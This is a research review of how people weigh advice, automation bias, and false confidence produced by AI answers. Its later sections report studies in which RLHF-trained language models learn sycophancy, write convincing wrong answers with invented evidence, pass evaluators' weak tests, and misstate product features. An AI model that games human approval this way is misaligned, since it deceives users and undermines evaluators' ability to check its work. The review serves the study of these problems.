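If evaluators in a test of persuasive outputs have to justify their verdicts, writing the justification may raise their confidence regardless of what they read. The control group should therefore have to write one too.

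### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists usually study advice with the judge-adviser system, a design that *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* traces to Sniezek and Buckley's work in 1995. A person in the role of judge estimates some quantity, sees an estimate that an adviser made independently, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the judge travels:

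$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

On the weight of advice measure, a judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it fully scores 1, and one who splits the difference scores 0.5. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, illustrates this with a question about when the Suez Canal opened. The judge says 1905 and the adviser says 1830. Suppose the judge then settles on 1885. That is a move of 20 years out of a possible 75, so the weight of advice is 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge's error has fallen from 36 years to 16. Splitting the difference would have reduced it to 1.5 years.

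The 30 students in Yaniv's first experiment, who answered 15 such questions for a bonus, gave advice an average weight of 0.27. Their advisers were other students, on average at least as accurate as they were. Yaniv used the correct dates to calculate that the best weights would have averaged 0.44. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already named this tendency to underweight advice egocentric discounting. Even the little weight the students gave to advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45, and raising every weight by 0.17 would have improved the final estimates by only another 3% to 6%, which Yaniv could not distinguish from chance.

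According to Yaniv, people discount advice because they know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. The students who knew more history, and so presumably had more reasons for their answers, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others. In a later experiment, the more knowledgeable judges gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17. Discounting advice may also be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants bring the habit from ordinary life, where trusting people too readily can turn out very badly.

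Discounting advice this heavily may give people only limited protection against a persuasive adviser. In Yaniv's third experiment, half of the advice pointed away from the truth, and judges did give that half somewhat less weight than the rest. But the weight of advice measures only how far an estimate moves toward the advice, and a judge can become much surer of an estimate without moving it. If the judge in the Suez example had said 1870, heard 1872 from the adviser, and kept to 1870, the weight of advice would be zero. Yet the judge might have given a 50% chance of being within five years of the truth before the advice and an 80% chance afterwards.

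*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports experiments that measured how advice affects confidence by asking people for probabilities across all possible answers. When a good adviser largely agreed with people, their best guesses and accuracy barely changed, but their confidence rose significantly. Since people are typically overconfident to begin with, agreement could leave them worse calibrated. The usual measure of advice taking, how far best guesses move, misses this effect and so understates how much advice people take.

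When an adviser reaches the same answer as a judge independently, the agreement is evidence that the answer is right, so a well-calibrated judge should become more confident. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the adviser heard the judge's answer first. People working together may also become less open to outsiders. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes experiments in which pairs were initially more accurate than individuals but lost that advantage once everyone could revise their estimates. The pairs would have been significantly more accurate had they yielded more to outside input.

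### Confident advisers

*Trust is a two way street* explains that people rarely know in advance whether advice is right, so they rely on signs such as the adviser's expertise and confidence. Price and Stone (2004) call reliance on an adviser's confidence the confidence heuristic. They asked students to compare fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. Two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked. The students also thought the adviser with the more extreme estimates knew more and had been right more often.

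The heuristic works reasonably well as long as confident people tend to be right. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this by pairing people without letting them meet and taking the answer of the more confident member of each pair. On most questions this did as well as letting pairs talk. But confidence follows what most people think, which can be wrong. On questions that most people get wrong, the more confident member was more likely to be wrong, and following them made the decisions worse.

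People mostly don't punish advisers for admitting doubt. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes earlier studies by Gaertig and Simmons in which people thought well of confident advisers but did not mind uncertain advice, such as a confident statement that a team has a 60% chance of winning. In 12 further studies with 17,615 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave people numerical forecasts with or without a range around them. In all but one study, people followed the forecast at least slightly more when it came with the range. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, add that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. When people apply the heuristic, they seem to reward an assured manner more than extreme claims, though not everyone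 does.

In experiments with human advisers, confident ones lost credibility when people saw their errors, but kept it when people could not check or had to pay to do so. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations form fast and may be easier to lose than to gain. But a wrong prediction can be due to incompetence or bad luck, and Leong (2017) suggests that someone who expected well of an adviser will lean towards blaming bad luck. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* found in experiments that overconfidence helped people sell their advice, and that competing for customers made them more overconfident.

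### When hard questions look like overconfidence

Sceptics have long argued that some of this overconfidence comes from the difficulty of the questions. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which is known as the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy demonstrated it with 82 students who took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and earned money for accurately estimating their scores. On average, the students slightly underestimated their scores on easy quizzes (8.64 estimated, 8.86 actual), were accurate on medium ones (5.93 estimated, 5.92 actual) and overestimated their scores on hard ones (1.50 estimated, 0.71 actual).

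Moore and Healy show that sensible people would produce this pattern. Someone who expects to get about 5 out of 10 on a quiz might finish a hard one feeling that they got 1. They know this feeling is imprecise and that most quizzes are not that hard, so their best estimate lies between the two figures, perhaps at 2. By the same reasoning, a feeling of 9 after an easy quiz becomes an estimate of 8. Statisticians call this pull towards the middle regression. A researcher who knows the true scores sees overestimation on the hard quiz, even though the person made good use of what they knew.

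The question format can add to false confidence. On a question with two answers, confidence in one's own verdict can't sensibly go below 50%. People who guess blindly and whose ratings vary randomly between 50% and 70% will therefore show about 10 points of false confidence, even if they have no wish to think well of themselves.

A related complaint is that researchers can make people look overconfident by their choice of questions. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by which one they have heard more about. This works for 80% of pairs drawn at random, and they report 80% confidence. If a quiz writer picks surprising pairs, for which the method works only half of the time, the person has 30 points of false confidence, though they would be perfectly calibrated on random pairs. Moore and Healy note that overconfidence does fall when researchers draw questions at random from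 a familiar set.

Overconfidence is not necessarily an illusion. Harvey (1997) objects that researchers who attribute it to regression seem to use the word for something different from what psychologists had set out to explain. Sieck (2006) found evidence that random error does not fully account for overconfidence and that fixation on one option is a mental cause of it. Tversky (1992), in the final report of *Decision Under Conflict*, argues that neglecting the credibility of evidence can itself explain why overconfidence varies with difficulty. Harvey concluded that no single theory covered everything that affects confidence.

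This matters whenever something that might raise confidence also lowers accuracy. Suppose that a persuasive version of some answers reduces evaluators' accuracy from 80% to 60%, while their average confidence falls from 80% to 70%. Their false confidence has risen from zero to 10 points, even though they are less sure than before. Smudged printouts that made the answers harder to read might have had the same effect. The evaluators are still harmed, since they are wrong more often and their confidence has fallen only half as much as their accuracy, but one could not tell from the score alone that persuasion was responsible.

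A researcher can deal with this by reporting changes in confidence and accuracy separately, and by adding a comparison group that sees no persuasive wording but gets questions hard enough to lower its accuracy to 60%. If that group's confidence also averages 70%, the 10 points of overconfidence come from the difficulty. If it averages 62%, the persuasive wording probably accounts for 8 of them.

The hard-easy effect can explain why confidence falls too little when accuracy falls, but not why confidence would rise. In Oskamp's experiment, confidence rose by 20 points while the questions stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed, so difficulty does not explain the rise. Nor does it explain the much larger rise that Jones and colleagues recorded after students talked to a chatbot. The choice of questions is a better objection to Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiment, which used questions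 the AI nearly always got wrong.

### From human advisers to AI

Oskamp's case-file study and Griffin and Tversky's coin study tested how people handle evidence without an adviser. There is little reason to expect readers to handle evidence better because a chatbot wrote it. Findings about advisers are less safe to apply to chatbots, because they depend on what people know about the source.

Discounting is the most doubtful case. Yaniv's judges saw a stranger's number without the reasoning behind it, whereas a chatbot can give reasons at whatever length the user wants. If Yaniv's explanation is right, people should discount an AI's advice less than a stranger's number. Consistent with this, the chatbot in Jones and colleagues' experiments persuaded more than half of the students who disagreed with it, even when it was arguing for the wrong answer.

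The confidence heuristic may persist when the adviser is a language model, but with much less justification. A person's tone carries some information because people who feel doubt often show it. A language model's tone depends heavily on how its developers trained it and can be unrelated to how confident the model is, as in DeVilling's example of a model that is 70% sure but phrases every answer as a flat assertion. Agreement is also less informative, because a chatbot has often just been given the user's opinion, whereas an adviser in the standard experiment has not seen the judge's estimate.

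Reputation may also protect people less when the adviser is a chatbot. Human advisers tend to work in one field, where clients can learn how good they are. A chatbot answers questions about medicine, law and history, and its accuracy in one field is weak evidence of its accuracy in another. Its developer can also replace the underlying model without changing the chatbot's name, so even a well-earned reputation may be based on a model that is no longer in use.

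Finally, the judge in a judge-adviser experiment forms an opinion before seeing any advice, while an evaluator usually sees an AI's answer first. If the evaluator makes no initial estimate, researchers cannot calculate the weight of advice, and the evaluator has no opinion of their own to favour. Yaniv's judges relied more on advice when they knew less, so an evaluator with no prior view of an unfamiliar subject may show little of the caution that these experiments found.

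## Automation bias and confidence in AI advice

People took advice from machines in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals long before they could ask a chatbot. Psychologists including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka noticed that these people sometimes relied on a machine's output instead of looking and thinking for themselves, and called this automation bias. Their definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, covers two errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine failed to flag it, such as overlooking a bug because an AI code checker reported nothing. A commission error is following a machine's bad recommendation, such as approving a faulty repair because the checker suggested it.

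In a classic demonstration of automation bias, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simple flight simulator with and without a computerised monitor. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

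The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students who watched the gauges without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for the others.

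The bias was hard to remove. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that adding another crew member made no difference, and neither did ordering students to verify every recommendation or putting the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching them about both types of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

The same errors have occurred in hospitals. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an incident involving the epilepsy drug Dilantin, in which a pharmacy staff member accepted the similarly named heart drug diltiazem in the ordering system. A nurse later noticed that the drug cabinet's display did not match a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, and trusted the display. According to a 2012 analysis by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which PSQH cites, clinicians gave up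 their own correct decisions for a machine's wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect among 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

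These figures measure how often radiologists were right, but not how sure they were. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that accuracy among people reading X-ray images rose 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell 4.8 points when it was wrong, but these changes don't measure confidence either. To find out whether an AI gives doctors false confidence, a clinical trial would have to collect a probability with each diagnosis. The experiments below did collect confidence ratings, but from members of the public doing low-stakes tasks.

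### Reliance, trust and confidence

To rely on an AI is to act on its advice. To trust it is to expect its advice to be good. Confidence here is confidence in one's own final answer, not in the AI. All three often rise together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other two:

- **Reliance alone.** A tourist whose train is cancelled follows an app's directions while doubting both the app and the route, because there is nobody else to ask.
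- **Trust alone.** A doctor thinks highly of a diagnostic system, but it is offline when a difficult patient arrives, and she is left with a diagnosis she is unsure of.
- **Confidence alone.** A historian asks a chatbot she considers useless for the date of a treaty, ignores the reply and remains certain of the date she already had in mind.

The students in Skitka's study relied on their automated aid more than their trust in it would suggest. They thought its recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both omission and commission.

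Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people which of three cities a photograph showed. The AI advising them was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. They adopted wrong advice 41% of the time and gained 7 points in accuracy from the AI, compared with 28% and 12 points for people whose AI was well calibrated. Despite this difference in reliance, the groups reported trusting their AIs about equally on a questionnaire.

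In a second experiment, the researchers told people whether their AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on their answers. Most people then recognised the overconfidence and followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their accuracy did not improve.

### Five experiments with wrong advice

Marcoccia and colleagues used film questions about visual details that people rarely describe online, so their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always invented an answer. One question was about the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and another was about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

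Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions, some with access to the AI and some without, and all could answer "I don't know". In Study 1a, people could send a question to the live model, which failed to reply to about one request in ten. Study 1b replaced the live model with stored answers from the same model. Studies 2 to 4 also paid some participants for accuracy. Study 4 automatically displayed the AI's answer next to every question, as search engines increasingly do.

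| Study | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly. Two of the 18 stored answers were right or nearly right (a green turtle and a white football kit), so a person who copied the AI every time could have scored up to 11%. The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%, about what copying alone would produce.

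Participants rated their confidence only in Study 2, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the unpaid groups, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Subtracting the percentage of correct answers from these averages gives about 2 points of false confidence without the AI and 66 points with it. These differences are approximate because the confidence question did not mention probabilities and "I don't know" is counted here as not correct.

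The paid participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, payment led people to consult the AI on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. Their confidence barely changed, at 73.5, and still exceeded their accuracy by about 56 points, the measure of false confidence. The researchers had predicted that payment would make people decline more often and that access to the AI would weaken this effect. In Study 3, with a reminder of the payment rule beside each question, payment did make people decline more often, but by a similar amount with and without the AI.

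Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if a participant is more than 50% sure. The paid group without the AI declined only 21% of the time, although their confidence averaged 37.7, so many of them probably guessed when they should have declined. The AI is evidently not the only reason participants were reluctant to say "I don't know."

Some of it may even have been due to the confidence question. The unpaid groups without AI in Studies 2 and 3 did the same task, but only the Study 2 group had to rate their confidence. That group declined to answer 17% of the time, compared with 32% in Study 3, while accuracy was 28% in both. Having to give a rating seems to have led people to guess wrongly instead of declining. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so other differences between them could have contributed. But if the explanation is right, asking for confidence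 can produce some of the errors that researchers then count as false confidence.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing over a limited part of a task, as people do with a calculator. Their three experiments used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems each suggest a quick wrong answer. The experiments and a small online replication involved 1,372 people in total. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

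Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale each time. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on only about half of the problems, but when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. Their average confidence in their answers was 77.0% overall, compared with 65.3% for people without the chatbot. Those for whom the chatbot had been wrong more often were not reliably less confident.

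In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Because they received both money and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. This time, people also rated their confidence in each answer before learning the result. Confidence averaged 82.2 on problems where they could consult the chatbot and 77.5 on the one problem where they couldn't, and it was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Confidence still predicted accuracy to some extent, with each 10-point increase associated with 22% higher odds of being correct.

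"Surrender" is an inference about what people were thinking. People would give the same wrong answer whether they copied the chatbot without reading or worked through its rationale and were persuaded. Earlier research on automation shows that both are possible. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes findings that some people looked at the information that would have exposed a machine's error and still made the error. Shaw and Nave did find that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong advice, and those who did better on a short intelligence test followed less. They also grant that deferring to a system that is usually better can be the best policy.

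### When people's confidence drifts towards the AI's

An AI can affect how sure people are of answers it had no part in. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, gave 270 people three rounds of 40 questions. Each question described a person by details such as age, education and job, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first and last rounds, participants worked alone. In the middle round, they gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to well calibrated. Participants were right only 64% of the time on their own.

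During the middle round, people's average confidence moved closer to the AI's, even though they gave each rating before seeing the AI's answer to that question. It stayed closer, though less so, in the last round, when they worked without the AI. Their accuracy did not change. In the middle round, moving towards the AI's confidence worsened calibration for the 201 of 270 people who were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and improved it for the 25 who were even more confident than the AI. The shift was weaker when people learned straight away whether they had been right.

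It is less certain that the AI's stated confidence caused the drift. Everyone saw the same AI, and no group did all three rounds without one. Practice could have made hesitant people surer, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat a task. The researchers point out that confidence moved in both directions, which is evidence against a general boost from having an AI, but not against this movement towards the middle. A stronger test would give one group an AI that averages 65% confidence and another an AI that averages 95%.

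The same experiment gives a reason not to use excessive reliance as a stand-in for false confidence. Among participants who could revise their answers after seeing the AI's, those with worse calibration were somewhat less likely to drop a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and somewhat more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. The researchers attribute this to most of these people being too sure of their first answers and sticking to them. A researcher who counted only how often people wrongly deferred to the AI would have rated the worse-calibrated participants as more careful.

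### The objection from artificial error rates

A researcher can make evaluators look overconfident by choosing which of an AI's errors to show them, just as a quiz writer can make people look overconfident by picking surprising pairs of cities. Suppose an evaluator has found a model right 95% of the time and accepts its answers with 95% confidence. If a researcher shows them 100 answers and has secretly arranged for half to be wrong, this well-calibrated evaluator will appear to have 45 points of false confidence.

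A control group does not solve the problem. People without the model have no track record to rely on, so they will be less sure. Subtracting their score from the evaluator's will make the model look responsible for the difference.

This objection is a serious problem for Marcoccia and colleagues' confidence result. A person who expects a chatbot to be right about films three times in four would sensibly report 75% confidence in its answers, almost exactly the average in Study 2. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, that person would show more than 60 points of false confidence. The expectation may also have been fair. When the researchers tried the six questions on three leading commercial models in July 2026, all three models got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the other five correctly.

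Shaw and Nave's first experiment allows a rough correction, because it gives people's accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. If the chatbot is right on a share $a$ of the problems, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 71.0\,a + 31.5\,(1-a)$$

Subtracting this from the average confidence of 77.0 gives the false confidence that people would have had at other error rates. People without the chatbot had 19.5 points of false confidence.

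| Chatbot right | People's accuracy | False confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 26 points |
| 67% | 58% | 19 points |
| 80% | 63% | 14 points |
| 95% | 69% | 8 points |

On these figures, the chatbot in the experiment raised false confidence by 6 or 7 points, but a chatbot that was right more than about two thirds of the time would have lowered it.

The correction assumes that people behave the same way at every error rate, which is unlikely. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to make automation bias more common, so people become worse at catching the remaining errors. If long experience with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time raised people's confidence from 77 to 89, their false confidence would return to 20 points, although they might also follow the chatbot more often and get more answers right. The type of error matters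 too. Shaw and Nave assigned the wrong answers at random, whereas real models tend to fail on harder problems, where people are also less able to notice mistakes.

Engineered errors are better for showing whether people become less sure when the AI is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the evaluator alone would be right 80% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model is right and the evaluator wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. When they disagree, the evaluator should therefore side with the model, but with a confidence of only 19/23, or 83%. When they agree, the evaluator can be 99% sure.

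Disagreements are more common when the model is wrong, so a sensible evaluator's confidence will average 86% on the model's wrong answers and 95% on its right ones. An evaluator who is equally confident in both is failing to use what they know. The gap of about 10 points stays the same however many wrong answers the researcher puts into the test.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment found no such gap, but this may be partly because of its materials. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, so bad advice would often have matched a person's own first thought and given them no reason to doubt it. A test would be more informative if the AI made errors that people would not make themselves.

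The objection is weaker against two other results. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not, so following the aid when it contradicted a gauge was a mistake, however rarely the aid failed. Checking the gauges did take attention that the students also needed for the tracking task. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants used the AI less when they were paid for accuracy, which they would have had no reason to do if they had been using it purely because they judged it to be their best source.

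In their income experiment, Li and colleagues found that people's confidence drifted even though the AI's stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy, so the drift did not depend on misleading advice. The AI's error rate in the test can't explain the effect away, because people were left with false confidence in their own unaided judgements.

Researchers could avoid the objection by using only a model's natural errors, but they would need far more data. An evaluator who checks 40 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time will see about two wrong ones, too few to show how that person handles errors. Adding wrong answers gives a usable estimate of people's confidence when the model is wrong. To estimate false confidence in ordinary use, researchers then have to weight that figure by the model's real error rate, and the added errors have to resemble real ones.

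## Why human approval can rise as judgement gets worse

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers decided which wrong answers people would see. Training a language model on human approval also influences which wrong answers people see, because wrong answers lose approval only when people notice they are wrong. Approval can then rise while evaluators get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a developer who tracks only approval will mistake the change for progress.

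### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Wen and colleagues describe RLHF using three scores for each output. Its true quality is whether the program works or the answer is right, and establishing this can take several experts with no time limit. Its human rating is what a hurried evaluator thinks of it. Its predicted rating comes from the reward model, which imitates human ratings. Training raises the predicted rating rather than the human rating because asking a person to rate every output would cost too much.

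People can usually see that something is wrong when predicted ratings differ from human ratings. Wen and colleagues, for example, mention a summarising model that earned high automatic scores for barely readable text. It is harder to notice when human ratings differ from true quality, because the people who would have to catch the errors are the ones making them. A reward model that imitates these people will tend to make the same errors, so a language model can learn to exploit them without interacting with a person.

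Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, and the paper concentrates on agreement with a mistaken belief that the user has expressed. Raters usually compare answers in pairs. If they choose answer A over answer B with probability $P$, an ideal reward model gives A a score that is higher by $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows with its score $r(y)$:

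$$\text{new probability of } y \;\propto\; \text{old probability of } y \times e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

An invented example shows the effect. A user's question contains a mistake, and the model initially goes along with it in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters slightly prefer the agreeable answers, choosing them over a correction 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If all the agreeable answers get one score and all the corrections get another, then

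$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \frac{3}{7} \times 1.5^{\,\beta}$$

The model agrees with the mistake 39% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, 76% when it is 5 and 96% when it is 10. Instead of training the model this way, developers can have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest predicted rating. With four answers, the chosen one would also agree with the mistake 76% of the time.

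Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. A behaviour becomes more common if, among the original model's answers, it tends to go with high values of $e^{\beta r}$. The proof works for any behaviour, so it covers answers that are wrong but sound right as well as answers that agree with the user. It also shows that the problem does not arise if the original model always corrects the mistake, because training then has no agreeable answers to favour. Raters can also prevent the problem by strongly preferring the correction in a few cases. If they prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average score slightly favours correction, and gentle training will reduce agreement.

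Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score the mistake above the correction, using factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they produced 64 agreeable answers and 64 corrections and scored them all. The agreeable answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on approval therefore seems to discourage this kind of error on most questions but encourage it on a large minority.

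### More approval and more mistakes

Wen and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether RLHF makes a model better at misleading human evaluators without anyone intending it. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, small even at the time. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators never saw the same question twice and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

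The researchers trained the reading model once on people's ratings of arguments about such passages and once on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This was a reasonable approximation of how the evaluators checked programs, since in a pilot study they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The program's correctness correlated with their verdicts at only 0.49.

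| | Reading, trained on ratings of arguments | Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved (false positive rate) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Laziness can't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later version's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the models' wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more believable evidence,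 some of it invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

Approval can also fail to reflect a real improvement. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead of approval, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to explain it, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The false positive rate rose much less than it had when the models were trained on approval.

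### What the confidence ratings show

Evaluators gave each output a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of being correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. After the model's training, readers approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programmers also approved more wrong programs, but mainly with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn that the payments were not a proper scoring rule.

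The payments gave programmers a financial reason to overstate their confidence. A programmer who claimed to be certain earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. One who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and one who was unsure earned $2. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for admitting ignorance. Readers earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, whatever confidence they stated, so they had no financial reason to state it carefully.

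The same payments applied before and after training, so they are unlikely to explain why confidence in wrong outputs went up. But because of the payments, the gap between the evaluators' real confidence and their accuracy is unknown. The gap has a known minimum only for the reading model trained on ratings of arguments. Evaluators were right about only 41.5% of its answers, and confidence in a choice between two options starts at 50%, so they had at least 8.5 points of false confidence, however honestly they reported it. No such minimum applies before training, when they were right 57.1% of the time, so the size of the increase is unknown for this model too. The study is much stronger evidence that false approvals increased than that calibration got worse.

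### A dispute about the training

It is uncertain whether ordinary training would have the same effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined Wen and colleagues' code and found that the reading model received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage during training, though the passages averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. In a rerun of the original training, the model ended up giving the same answer, "A" or "B", to almost every question.

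Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the training with a newer model, Llama 3.1. When they gave both models the whole passage and let the language model reason before answering, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the predicted rating no longer rose while accuracy fell. Looking for a fall in accuracy is a stricter test than looking for the pattern in Wen and colleagues' main result, where approval rose while correctness hardly changed. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would have approved more of the new model's remaining errors.

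*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many companies shorten texts in training because they lack the computing power to do otherwise, and that the study withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. The critics find this unrealistic. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions. They question how often it happens when developers train on the judgements of paid raters. The critics also found shortened problem descriptions in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of that result.

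The critique weakens Wen and colleagues' study as evidence about typical training. The study still shows that human evaluators approved more of the later model's answers while judging them less accurately, whatever made those answers convincing. The flawed setup may even resemble the situation that worries safety researchers, in which a task is too hard for the model to do and too hard for the evaluator to check.

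*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a simulated online shop, which a lack of information can't explain. The study tested small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. When Llama-3-8b had information showing that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it still said the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Tests of the model's internal probabilities suggested that it had mostly kept track of the truth but had stopped reporting it. The study did not measure how confident customers became.

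### What people like and what makes them sure

Sycophancy is the best-studied behaviour that people like and that may harm their judgement. To show that approval hides the harm, an experiment would ideally measure people's ratings of the AI, their accuracy and their confidence together. Five recent studies have measured different parts of this combination.

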